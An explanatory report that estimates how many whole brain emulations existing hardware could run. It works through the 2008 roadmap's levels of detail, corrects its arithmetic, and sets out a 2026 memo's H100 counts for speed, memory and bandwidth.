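# How many brain emulations hardware could run when emulation first becomes feasible

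## What a brain emulation is and what decides how many can run

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the causal workings of one particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has yet made one of a human brain. Science fiction usually calls the process "uploading".

An emulation would be software, so its owner could copy it and run the copies on any suitable computer that was available. The number that could run at once therefore depends on the computers that exist when the first emulation works. A handful would be valuable for research, but millions would be a labour force. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) estimated that an emulation running on a million dollars' worth of computing could roughly compete with human workers, and expected a dramatic economic shift if many could run from the start.

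### From a brain to a running model

Most later work starts from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a report that came out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. It divides emulation into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and running the resulting model.

With present methods, scanning destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph every slice through an electron microscope, in enough detail to show the junctions between cells. Interpretation software then turns the pictures into a list of parts by following each cell from slice to slice, finding the junctions, and estimating what kind of cell each one is and how strongly it acts on its neighbours. Much of this is inference, because electron microscope images show the shapes of cells well but reveal little of their chemistry. Finally, a computer runs the model, calculating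 from moment to moment how each part changes in response to the parts that touch it. The model also needs at least a rough simulated body and surroundings to provide sensory input and respond to its movement signals.

Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a small example of the last stage, a 2024 model from the University of California, Berkeley, with the wiring of all 140,000 or so neurons in a fruit fly's brain. The researchers sent artificial sugar signals into the model's taste neurons and let the activity spread. The resulting patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced an act of feeding and grooming. But most of the model was inactive during the test, and it could not fly, court or learn.

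Emulating a brain does not require a theory of how it thinks. Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis was that a complete list of the brain's parts, plus the local rules by which each part changes, would be enough, and that the running model would be intelligent whether or not its makers understood why. They conceded that some understanding is necessary in practice, at least to know which features of the tissue to record.

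They also hoped that emulation would not require a model of every atom. A computer emulator can ignore the electric currents inside a chip, because the chip's logic does not depend on their fine detail. The brain may have a similar cut-off, a level of detail below which processes make no difference to behaviour. Turbulent fluids have no such cut-off, and if brains have none either, emulation is infeasible. No one knows where the cut-off lies, and its position makes an enormous difference to how much computing power an emulation needs.

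### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation. An emulation matches a system's outputs by reproducing the internal causes that lead to them, whereas a simulation need only match the outputs.

They also put the distinction in symbols. A brain has a state x, which changes at each step according to a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input. Its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X, rule F and output function G. The model simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f when each state of the model is paired with one state of the brain. This excludes a model whose internal steps are quite different from the brain's and whose outputs match only because someone chose G cleverly.

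The definition may be impossible to meet if taken strictly. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which a tiny initial error grows until two runs have little in common. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a softer standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that in practice nobody could distinguish what the model does from what the original brain might have done.

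*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 2008 distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out. An emulation would either recall the event or find that it had no memory of it. The language model can't do this because the diary holds too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

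Counting good imitations of people as emulations would give a far larger number of copies, because imitation takes far less hardware. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, assumes that one running instance of a leading language model occupies 8 to 16 AI chips, while an emulation would occupy tens of thousands.

Many published estimates of an emulation's computing requirements assume a brain whose synapses never change permanently. According to the memo, such a frozen model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could form no new memories. Sandberg and Bostrom require an emulation of an individual to keep most of the original's memories and skills, and they expected even a generic human emulation to have the full range of human learning. Estimates for frozen models are therefore better read as lower bounds on what an emulation that can learn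 would require.

### Neurons, synapses and the units of computing

A neuron is a cell that adds up the signals reaching it and, when the total crosses a threshold, sends out a brief electrical pulse called a spike. A synapse is the junction through which one neuron's spike makes another neuron more or less likely to fire. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and, by the memo's figure, 170 trillion synapses, or about 2,000 per neuron. Synapses therefore tend to account for most of the computation needed to run a model. They also account for most of the data needed to describe a brain. At the memo's rough allowance of 100 bits per synapse, the wiring takes up about two petabytes (two million gigabytes), and data specific to the neurons adds less than one per cent.

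Computing speed is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation adds or multiplies two numbers. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the simplest common model of a spiking neuron, which tracks only the neuron's voltage, takes 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond. Simulating one neuron in real time therefore takes 4,000 to 40,000 FLOP/s, not counting its synapses.

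Memory capacity is how much data a chip can hold, and memory bandwidth is how fast it can read and write that data. A chip with a large memory but a slow connection to it spends most of its time waiting for data. Schons regards this as the main computing obstacle for brain models today.

Most recent estimates use the H100, a chip Nvidia makes for AI data centres, as a yardstick. The memo gives it 80 gigabytes of memory, a bandwidth of about 3 terabytes per second and a speed of 67 trillion FLOP/s for this kind of work. The H100 is much faster at the dense matrix arithmetic of AI, but a brain model cannot use the circuits that do this arithmetic because its connections are sparse and irregular. Other chips are measured in H100-equivalents, a unit that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses to add up computing capacity across different designs. Two chips of equal speed can have very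 different amounts of memory, in which case a conversion by speed alone would misstate how many emulations they could hold.

An emulation runs in real time if it simulates one second of brain activity every second. Counts of emulations normally assume this speed, and they mean little unless some speed is specified. Sandberg pointed out that a slower emulation needs proportionally less computing power, so a project that needs only a slow one might succeed earlier.

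### The number of copies as a ratio

With these units the count is a simple division:

copies = (total hardware × share given to emulations) ÷ (hardware per copy)

This report counts every running copy, including multiple copies of the same person. Once one scan has produced a working model, running a second copy requires another set of chips but not another brain scan. Sandberg noted that if scanning is the hard part, a few brains may serve as templates for a great many emulations.

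Total hardware is the easiest term to estimate, but the figure goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled during 2025. The share that goes to emulations depends on economics and politics, since nearly all of those chips already have paying uses. The memo calls one per cent a generous allocation.

Hardware per copy is much the hardest. A chip can run short of speed, memory capacity or memory bandwidth, and an emulation needs enough chips to satisfy all three demands. So one works out the number of chips that each demand would require by itself and takes the largest. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that an emulation and a chip look like this:

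| | One emulation needs | One chip offers | Chips required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100,000 trillion FLOP/s | 100 trillion FLOP/s | 1,000 |
| Memory capacity | 1,000,000 gigabytes | 100 gigabytes | 10,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,000 terabytes per second | 2 terabytes per second | 2,000 |

Memory capacity runs out first, so each copy needs 10,000 chips and leaves most of their arithmetic power idle. If the world has 50 million such chips, one per cent of them (500,000) could run 50 copies, and all of them could run 5,000.

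Now suppose a programmer finds a way to halve the arithmetic. The count is still 50, because arithmetic was never what ran short. Halving the memory, on the other hand, doubles the count to 100. Speed behaves oddly too. As AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* points out, an emulation that runs twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but about the same memory. In the example, then, slowing the copies down makes no room for more of them, whereas all 50 could run at up to five times real time before bandwidth became the tighter limit. (This ignores the links between chips. Thousands of chips that share one brain must keep exchanging spikes, and delays in those links could hold the speed well below that.)

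Older work often skipped this step. Sandberg's 2014 model includes only processing speed, because he thought enough storage would very likely exist many years before enough speed. That was a reasonable guess, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years and memory bandwidth only 1.6-fold. The memo's figures imply that one fairly detailed brain model would need over forty times as many chips for bandwidth as for arithmetic if the program refreshes every synapse at every time step. An estimate based on FLOP/s alone can therefore be badly wrong, nearly always by overstating how many copies can run.

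Estimates vary widely even when they consider only computing speed. AI Impacts' *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?* did the same division for an earlier stock of hardware. Median estimates of the brain's computing power gave about a hundred or a thousand extra brains, while the upper limit was just under a hundred million. Most of that gap comes from uncertainty about how much computing power one brain needs.

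### Hardware overhang and the two pictures

In Sandberg's model, the first emulation arrives when there is enough computing power, a project with the budget to buy it, a scanner that can capture at least one human brain in sufficient detail, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. If budget counts as part of computing, there are three requirements, and the last one to be met sets the date of the first emulation. A world is hardware-limited if computing comes last, scanning-limited if scanning does, and neuroscience-limited if neuroscience does.

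Hardware overhang is the computing capacity that already exists when the first emulation works, minus what that emulation needs. The term comes from AI forecasting. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses it for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone writes the software. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about a talk he gave with Carl Shulman, observed that brain emulation could also have an overhang if neuroscience delayed it while computers kept improving.

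How many emulations can run in the first months depends on which technology was ready last. If it was computing, the first emulation fills the largest machine its makers can afford, leaving little room for a second, and the number grows only as fast as people build more hardware. If it was scanning or neuroscience, computers have long been powerful enough, and the owners of the first working model can run thousands or millions of copies about as fast as they can get machines.

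The two pictures are closer than they look, because the largest machine an emulation's makers can afford is much smaller than all the hardware in the world. In the invented example, a laboratory that owns exactly 10,000 chips can run only one emulation, so it is limited by hardware. But the rest of the world has 5,000 times as many chips, which could run 5,000 copies if their owners gave up their other uses. So even if enough computing power is the last requirement to be met, the first emulation may be alone only because nobody else will pay to run a second.

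## The 2008 roadmap's computing cost for each level of detail

The hardware needed to run one copy depends mainly on the level of detail, meaning the finest biological process that the model represents. After the 2007 workshop, Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels, from abstract mental functions to quantum physics, and estimated the speed and memory that most of them would require. Researchers still cite these estimates, though Sandberg and Bostrom meant them only as orders of magnitude and called them "quite debatable".

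### Scale separation

Emulation depends on a cut-off in detail, which requires what physicists call scale separation. This means that two kinds of process differ so much in size, speed or energy that one can predict the larger or slower process without following the smaller or faster one. Sandberg and Bostrom saw several places where the brain might have such a gap. One is the synapse, where a simple rule for its strength and how that strength changes might replace the underlying chemistry. Another lies between single molecules and concentrations, in which case a model could record how much of each chemical a small volume contains and ignore where each molecule is. They thought a gap above the level of the single neuron less likely, and cited an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's decision about what it had sensed. That result is hard to explain with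 a model that keeps only averages over groups of cells.

Modellers could test how much detail an emulation needs by building the same small piece of nervous system at several levels of detail and looking for the coarsest version that still behaves like the finest one. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still described which biological details are necessary as a central, unresolved question.

### Less understanding, more computing

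In general, each step down the list requires more computing but less understanding. A coarse model takes little computing to run, but somebody has to discover the rule that sums up everything it leaves out. At the top of the list, this means knowing how the mind represents and processes information, which amounts to solving artificial intelligence. Near the bottom, the rules are the mechanics of molecules, which physicists already understand well. The data at that level are simple, just the identity and position of each molecule, but enormous in quantity.

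*Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (Izhikevich, 2004) compares eleven models of a single neuron by the number of operations each takes per simulated millisecond and by how many of twenty known firing patterns it can produce. The most realistic, the 1952 Hodgkin-Huxley model, takes 1,200 operations. It calculates the currents through ion channels, the pores in a cell's membrane that let charged atoms in and out. Izhikevich's own model has only two variables, takes 13 operations and can produce all twenty patterns.

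The short model needs about ninety times less computation, but finding it took a mathematical analysis of how the Hodgkin-Huxley equations behave. Its parameters also no longer correspond to anything measurable in tissue. The comparison covers only the body of the cell. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that a neuron's branches may do a good deal of computing themselves, which a model that treats the cell as a single point would miss.

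Conversely, a project with plenty of computing but little neuroscience could try a finer level of detail, as long as its scanner captured that detail. So if neuroscience arrives late, some of the hardware that looks spare might be used to make up for what the modellers don't understand.

### How the estimates work

Sandberg and Bostrom adapted their list from one that John Fiala, a workshop participant, had introduced. For each level they guessed how many parts the model must keep track of, how much arithmetic each part takes, and how often the computer must update it:

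FLOP/s = number of parts × operations per part at each step × steps per second

memory = number of parts × bytes per part

The levels that matter most here, with the figures as they published them, are these:

| Level | Parts | Operations per part | Steps per second | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹³ connections | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
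| 4. Spiking network | 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 1,000 | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10²² | 10,000 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10¹⁸ concentrations | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10²⁵ | 1 million |
| 7. Proteome | 10¹⁹ concentrations | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10²⁶ | 10 million |
| 10. Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 1,000 | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ |

Level 4 models the spikes of each neuron and the changing state of each synapse. It has 100 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁵ synapses in total. Its time step of one millisecond roughly matches the precision that Sandberg and Bostrom thought a faithful model would need for spike timing, which was between 0.4 and 1.4 milliseconds.

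Level 5 adds the voltages and currents inside each cell. The model divides every neuron into about 10,000 compartments, each small enough to have nearly the same voltage throughout, and calculates the current through each compartment's ion channels. Channels can open in a tenth of a millisecond, so the model runs 10,000 steps per second. Level 6 assumes ten times as many compartments and adds the concentrations of about a hundred kinds of small molecules in each. Level 7 includes proteins, which raises the number of kinds to a thousand. Level 10 tracks the position and velocity of every molecule.

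The memory needed grows much more slowly than the arithmetic in the middle of this range. Going from level 4 to level 5 increases the memory needed by a quarter but, according to the published figures, multiplies the arithmetic by 10,000.

These figures leave out the simulated body and surroundings. The roadmap estimates that a body would take about a hundred trillion FLOP/s and a convincing environment several hundred trillion. That is negligible compared with what a level 4 brain needs, but not compared with what a level 3 brain needs.

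### What the workshop participants expected

In an informal poll, workshop participants roughly agreed that emulation would require a level of detail between 4 and 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought that the first emulations might have to use level 8 or 9, which track the states of protein complexes and their positions in the cell, but that most mature emulations could run at level 4 or 5 once people understood the basics. Fiala thought that capturing what is specific to one person's brain would require at least level 4, and probably level 6 or finer. Others put the minimum for an individual at level 5.

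The poll is weak evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom thank thirteen participants by name, including philosophers and an economist as well as people who worked on brains. Sandberg still used the result in his 2014 forecasting model. He drew the required level at random from a bell curve with a spread of one level, and centred the curve on detailed electrophysiology because of the workshop consensus.

Even if the consensus is right, the number of copies remains highly uncertain, because levels 4 to 6 require from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. If speed were the only limit, computers that could run ten million copies at level 4 could run only one at level 6.

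Much of the disagreement is about how synapses learn. About 200 chemicals take part in changing a synapse's strength. If a model has to follow that whole network, it belongs at level 6. But Sandberg and Bostrom noted that many of these chemicals may be parallel ways of doing the same few jobs, such as starting a change and maintaining it. They thought it very likely that a handful of variables per synapse would reproduce most of what experimenters observe, which would keep the model at level 4 or 5. They admitted that nobody had a firm estimate.

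Glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, add a smaller uncertainty. They pass chemical signals among themselves and affect nearby neurons. If an emulation had to model these signals in detail, it would need at least ten times the memory. The amount of arithmetic would grow by a much smaller factor, because glial signals take seconds rather than milliseconds.

### Errors in the arithmetic

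Some of the published figures do not follow from their own inputs. The slips range from harmless to serious.

At level 4, multiplying 10¹⁵ connections by 10 operations and 1,000 steps per second gives 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, ten times the published 10¹⁸. This discrepancy hardly matters, because 10¹⁵ was a high estimate of the number of synapses. Using the more recent figure of 170 trillion gives 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so the published number is about right by accident.

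The level 5 figure is ten times too high. It multiplies 1,000 operations by the 10,000 time steps in a second, but the label in the original table shows that the 1,000 operations cover a whole millisecond, or ten steps. Izhikevich counted 120 operations for each step of a tenth of a millisecond. Multiplying by the 1,000 milliseconds in a second instead gives a total of 10²¹ FLOP/s. With both corrections, electrophysiology requires 100 times as much computation as a spiking network, rather than 10,000 times.

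A 2006 simulation that Sandberg and Bostrom describe provides a rough check. It ran on an IBM supercomputer and modeled 22 million Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, each with six compartments, and 11 billion synapses. The machine had a nominal speed of 11.5 trillion FLOP/s and took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second. That is about six million operations per synapse per simulated second, so simulating 10¹⁵ synapses in real time would take about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. This estimate falls between the corrected and published figures, and it probably overstates the arithmetic actually performed, because programs seldom reach a machine's nominal speed.

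The worst mistakes are in an appendix that collects various writers' estimates of the brain's computing capacity. The last row gives the roadmap's own estimate for a brain of Hodgkin-Huxley compartments, 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The calculation multiplies 10¹⁵ compartments by Izhikevich's figure of 1,200 operations, but treats that figure as operations per second when it is per millisecond. The answer should be 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) converts the figure correctly, to 1.2 million FLOP/s for one Hodgkin-Huxley neuron. Anyone who relied on the appendix would think a detailed electrical model needs as little computation as a simple spiking one, and would overestimate the number of emulations that hardware could run by a factor of a thousand.

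The same row gives the memory as 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits, which must be a misprint because it is over four times the main table's figure for a model of every molecule in the brain. At 14 bytes per compartment, the memory comes to 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits, or 14,000 terabytes, which is close to the main table's figure for level 5.

The arithmetic behind the level 6 figure is correct, but it rests on a doubtful assumption. At level 5, after correction, each variable needs about 100,000 operations per second. At level 6 each needs ten million, because the calculation gives every chemical 1,000 operations per step, which would easily cover all the electrical activity of a compartment. At the level 5 rate, level 6 would need 10²³ FLOP/s. Level 7 has the same problem, and Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that producing proteins from genes takes minutes to hours, so a program could update it far less often. The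 upper end of the seven-order-of-magnitude range is therefore uncertain, and the real spread between levels 4 and 6 may be closer to four or five orders of magnitude.

Converting the figures into H100s, at 67 trillion FLOP/s and 80 gigabytes each, shows which corrections change the number of copies:

| Level | H100s for speed, as published | H100s for speed, corrected | H100s for memory |
|---|---|---|---|
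| 4 | 15,000 | 150,000 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 150 million | 15 million | 125,000 |
| 6 | 150 billion | 150 billion (1.5 billion at the level 5 rate) | 12.5 million |

At level 4, the error hardly changes the total number of chips, because memory alone requires 100,000, but it does change which resource runs out first. At level 5, arithmetic is the main constraint with either figure, so correcting the error allows ten times as many copies.

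### The forecast years

Sandberg and Bostrom went on to estimate when a million dollars would buy a big enough computer. They used two trends for speed. Ordinary computers were improving tenfold per dollar every 6.4 years, and supercomputers every 3.7 years. Memory per dollar was growing tenfold every 4.8 years. Extending those lines gave the following dates:

| Level | Enough memory | Enough speed, ordinary computers | Enough speed, supercomputers |
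|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | before 2008 | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | 2019 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | 2019 | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | 2029 | 2087 | 2044 |
| 7 | 2034 | 2093 | 2048 |
| 10 | 2069 | 2201 | 2111 |

A project with a billion dollars could have the speed 19 years earlier on the slow trend and 11 years earlier on the fast one. The rough conclusion of "Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" was that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if the electrophysiology level is detailed enough. On the slow trend, only the billion-dollar project would meet that date, getting its machine in 2049.

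These dates are for hardware alone and assume that the trends continue unbroken. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* later quoted both sets of dates for levels 4 to 6 unchanged, along with the uncorrected processing figures.

The supercomputer dates are also flawed because the line starts from Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos National Laboratory that passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008 but cost about $100 million, not $1 million. The price formula in the roadmap's appendix puts a million-dollar machine at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in about 2015, 10¹⁸ in about 2026 and 10²² in about 2041, each about seven years later than the table.

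Even the later dates now look too early. A speed of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s takes about 15,000 H100s, which a million dollars would cover only if each cost less than $70, but an H100 sells for tens of thousands of dollars. The slow trend has been more accurate so far. It predicted that a million dollars would buy 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by 2023, and fifteen H100s provide that speed for less.

The memory forecast was wrong too. It implied a price of about 12 cents per gigabyte in 2019 (8,000 terabytes for a million dollars), but working memory still costs dollars per gigabyte. This error is more awkward because Sandberg and Bostrom expected the memory requirement to be easier to meet than the speed requirement.

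In the 2008 roadmap's data, memory per dollar grew tenfold every 4.8 years, but the time a computer took to reach an item in that memory took almost 19 years to improve by the same factor. The roadmap noted that refreshing everything in memory would take longer and longer, and suggested that an emulation might have to run on many small processors, each with its own memory, rather than on a few powerful ones. But it did not estimate memory bandwidth for any level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues now identify memory capacity and the links between chips, rather than raw speed, as the main hardware bottlenecks for models of mammal brains.

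## Newer estimates that count operations, memory and bandwidth

Two recent works go further than the 2008 roadmap, which left out memory bandwidth. In the hardware chapter of their 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the operations and memory that two brain models would need. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calculated how many chips the more detailed model would need. It then adjusted that number for biology the model leaves out and for computation that a better program could avoid. The memo's author posts on LessWrong as djbinder, according to the news aggregator Pulse Augur.

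### The two reference models

The simpler model uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, whose only variable is a voltage that rises when signals arrive, slowly leaks away between them and resets after each spike. Each spike that reaches a synapse produces a current that rises and fades along a fixed curve called an alpha function. Zanichelli and colleagues describe this model as a simplified lower bound. For instance, its neurons can't fire in bursts, and its synapses respond the same way regardless of their recent activity.

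The other model, which they call moderately complex, divides each neuron into five compartments and applies the Hodgkin-Huxley equations to each. Current flows between neighbouring compartments, so a branch of the cell can respond to its own inputs before the cell body does. The roadmap's electrophysiology level had 10,000 compartments per neuron, but Zanichelli and colleagues cite work suggesting that two to five are enough in many situations. The synapses follow the Tsodyks-Markram model, which gives each synapse a limited stock of resources. Each spike uses up part of the stock, which then recovers, so a rapid burst has a different effect from the same number of spikes spread out. Both brain models are frozen, meaning their synapses never change permanently.

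The detailed model runs 10,000 steps per simulated second. According to the report's data files, it takes 3.45 million FLOP/s for each neuron and 80,000 FLOP/s for each synapse. For a human brain this gives:

neurons: 86 billion × 3.45 × 10⁶ = 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

synapses: 170 trillion × 8 × 10⁴ = 1.36 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

total: about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

Synapses account for 98 per cent of the total operations. A synapse takes only eight operations per step, compared with 345 for a neuron, but each neuron has about 2,000 synapses.

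The neuron figure looks reasonable. Izhikevich's count of 120 operations per step for one Hodgkin-Huxley compartment would give 600 operations for five compartments, a little under twice the neuron figure. The synapse figure matters far more and has less research behind it. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that few publications have measured how much computation synapse models need, even though synapses often account for most of the total.

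The total is also close to the corrected figure of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for the roadmap's spiking network. This is mostly a coincidence, because the newer model has about a sixth as many synapses but updates each one ten times as often.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the website that accompanies the report, rounds the requirement for a human brain to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and one to three petabytes of memory. A mouse brain needs about a thousandth of that. These figures cover running a finished model. Fitting the model to experimental data beforehand could also take a great deal of computing, but the report doesn't estimate how much because that depends too heavily on the method and the data. This omission affects the number of copies less than it might seem, since a project would fit a model once and could then copy it.

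### From operations to chips

Zanichelli and colleagues concluded that a human emulation would need a very large cluster, but one within reach of leading AI companies. They compared the requirement with Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s that the AI company xAI had assembled, which had a theoretical speed of over 10²⁰ FLOP/s. On that basis, Colossus could run about seven copies.

According to the memo, however, this is the speed of the H100's matrix circuits, which a brain model cannot use. The chip's other circuits run at about 130 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so all of Colossus reaches 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, slightly less than a single copy needs.

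The memo works out three separate chip counts for the detailed model, using 32-bit numbers:

| Resource | One emulation needs | One H100 offers | H100s required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 67 trillion FLOP/s | 209,000 |
| Memory capacity | 2.7 petabytes | 80 gigabytes | 34,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 27 million terabytes per second | 3 terabytes per second | 9 million |

The memory figure allows 16 bytes per synapse, enough for three changing quantities and the address of the receiving neuron. The bandwidth figure assumes the program reads those 16 bytes for every synapse 10,000 times per second. It leaves out the time needed to write the new values back.

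Bandwidth is by far the tightest limit. An H100 takes about 27 milliseconds to read through its whole memory once, and this program needs to read every synapse every tenth of a millisecond. A spike often takes a millisecond or so to get from one neuron to the next, so the program could fetch a synapse once, compute ten steps and then write it back. This tenfold saving would bring the count down to 900,000 chips. The memo's final estimate is 400,000 to a million H100s for an emulation that updates everything at every step.

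Bandwidth has become the problem because chip designers have improved it much more slowly than arithmetic. Links between chips have improved the least, by only 1.4-fold every two years according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At the growth rates they report, arithmetic becomes about 240 times faster over ten years, while memory becomes ten times faster and links five times faster.

Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than processing speed. In 2004 Japan's Earth Simulator had a speed of 41 trillion FLOP/s and 10 terabytes of memory. El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer, has about 42,000 times the speed but only 540 times the memory.

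The gap already affects working brain simulations. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which Cremonesi and colleagues identified memory bandwidth and delays between processors as the main bottlenecks for every kind of neuron simulation they examined, from single-point neurons to cells with many compartments. A forecast that assumes an emulation will get cheaper as fast as chips gain FLOP/s therefore overestimates the number of copies.

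### Updating synapses only when a spike arrives

The program behind the table is clock-driven, meaning that it updates every synapse at every step. Nearly all of these updates are unnecessary, because neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times per second on average. In more than 99.9 per cent of updates, no spike has arrived and the synapse just drifts slightly closer to rest.

An event-driven program leaves a synapse alone until a spike reaches it. It can do this because the drift follows a known formula. If a quantity x returns to its resting value x₀ with time constant τ, then after any interval Δt

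x(t + Δt) = x₀ + (x(t) − x₀) × e^(−Δt/τ)

The program can therefore jump to the next spike instead of taking thousands of small steps. The Tsodyks-Markram model has three such quantities for each synapse. The memo allows 75 operations for updating them and 18 for the effect of the spike and for bookkeeping, or about 100 per spike. A synapse that receives one spike per second then takes 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000, an 800-fold saving. At three spikes per second, the saving is about 270-fold.

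The saving for the whole brain is much smaller, because the neurons still have to be updated at every step. Their voltages change continuously, and the Hodgkin-Huxley equations have no simple formula for calculating a later voltage directly. At one spike per second, the synapses now take 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and the neurons still take 3.0 × 10¹⁷, so the total falls by a factor of 44. Even if synapses needed no computation, the factor would be under 50. Zanichelli and colleagues' own figures for the human brain therefore contradict their statement that event-driven synapses would reduce the total by several orders of magnitude even in their more complex model.

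The speed-up would be smaller on real hardware. When a neuron fires, the chip has to fetch data for its roughly 2,000 outgoing synapses from scattered places in memory, which chips like the H100 do slowly. The memo infers a threefold slowdown from this, based on tests of Brian2CUDA, a program that runs brain models on graphics chips. Passing spikes between chips could slow the synaptic work by another factor of two to five. Allowing for these slowdowns and for uncertainty about firing rates, the memo estimates a realistic speed-up of 10 to 50 times, with a central value of about 25.

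The software would also need work. Zanichelli and colleagues report that most simulation programs for graphics chips still lack event-driven features, and that the advantage of event-driven simulation shrinks in large, densely connected networks where many neurons fire at once. Some experimental chips, called neuromorphic chips, are designed to be event-driven. The largest neuromorphic system they mention is Hala Point, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories and which holds 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Matching the number of synapses in a human brain would take about 1,300 of these machines.

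### Learning, precision and pruning

Event-driven updating doesn't reduce the memory capacity needed, because the machine must store every synapse whether or not a spike is about to reach it. With a 25-fold speed-up, the arithmetic needs only about 8,000 H100s, but the memory still needs 34,000. Beyond that point, the number of bytes per synapse matters most.

Including long-term plasticity, the lasting change in synapses that underlies memory, raises that number. Models of it track extra quantities for each synapse, such as a trace of recent spikes, the local calcium concentration and markers for whether a change has become permanent. The memo allows 16 more bytes per synapse for these, which doubles the memory required to 5.4 petabytes, the capacity of 68,000 H100s.

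Most of the processes that change synapses add little arithmetic. The best-known learning rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, strengthens a synapse if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it if the order is reversed. An emulation needs to apply this rule only when neurons spike. Other processes, such as growing new synapses, take minutes or longer, so an emulation needs to update them at most once per second.

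Calcium is harder to handle because in some models its level at each synapse changes continuously and controls learning, so the program may have to keep updating it between spikes. The memo assumes that 100 updates per second would be enough and doubles its arithmetic estimate for plasticity as a whole. According to the memo, 1,000 updates per second would take more arithmetic but no more chips, because memory capacity would still determine how many chips are needed.

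That overlooks bandwidth. Reading and rewriting a four-byte calcium value for every synapse 100 times per second would use the full bandwidth of about 45,000 H100s, or 450,000 at 1,000 times per second. An emulation that can learn might therefore need about as much hardware as the clock-driven version, unless modellers find a calcium rule that also needs updating only when spikes occur.

Storing quantities at lower precision, in 16 bits instead of 32, halves their size and roughly doubles the speed of the arithmetic. The address of the receiving neuron must stay at full length, so memory per synapse falls from 16 bytes to 10 rather than 8. The memo assumes that total memory falls by a third, to about 3.5 petabytes.

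Storing values in 16 bits makes them less accurate. A 16-bit number has about three significant digits, so adding 0.0001 to 1 leaves it at exactly 1. This is a problem for learning, where a synapse may change through many tiny steps, because rounding would erase each one. According to the memo, plasticity data might have to stay at 32 bits, which would bring the total to about 4.5 petabytes, enough to fill the memory of 56,000 H100s.

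The last way to save memory is pruning, which means deleting the weakest synapses. A minority of synapses are much stronger than the rest, so the memo suggests that a model might work without the weakest 50 to 90 per cent, which would cut the memory needed by a factor of two to ten. The memo assumes a milder reduction in its central case, to about 2 petabytes, and 1 petabyte in its optimistic case.

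Nobody has validated pruning in a detailed brain model, and it might not work. Thousands of weak inputs may matter together even if none matters alone, and a synapse that is weak today might have been strengthened later. Pruning half the synapses also fits poorly with Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, which requires even a minimal brain emulation to be constrained by an accurate map of the brain's synapses. Experimenters could test pruning fairly easily by deleting synapses from a working fly model and seeing when its behaviour changes.

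Applied one after another, with the memo's central assumptions, the corrections have these effects:

| Correction | H100s for speed | H100s for memory capacity |
|---|---|---|
| None (clock-driven, no lasting learning) | 209,000 | 34,000 |
| Event-driven synapses | 8,000 | 34,000 |
| Long-term plasticity | 18,000 | 68,000 |
| 16-bit numbers | 9,000 | 44,000 |
| Moderate pruning | at most 9,000 | 25,000 |

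The memo concludes that running one emulation in real time takes 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, with a central estimate of 20,000. At $2 per chip per hour, one emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 per hour to run, with a central estimate of $40,000.

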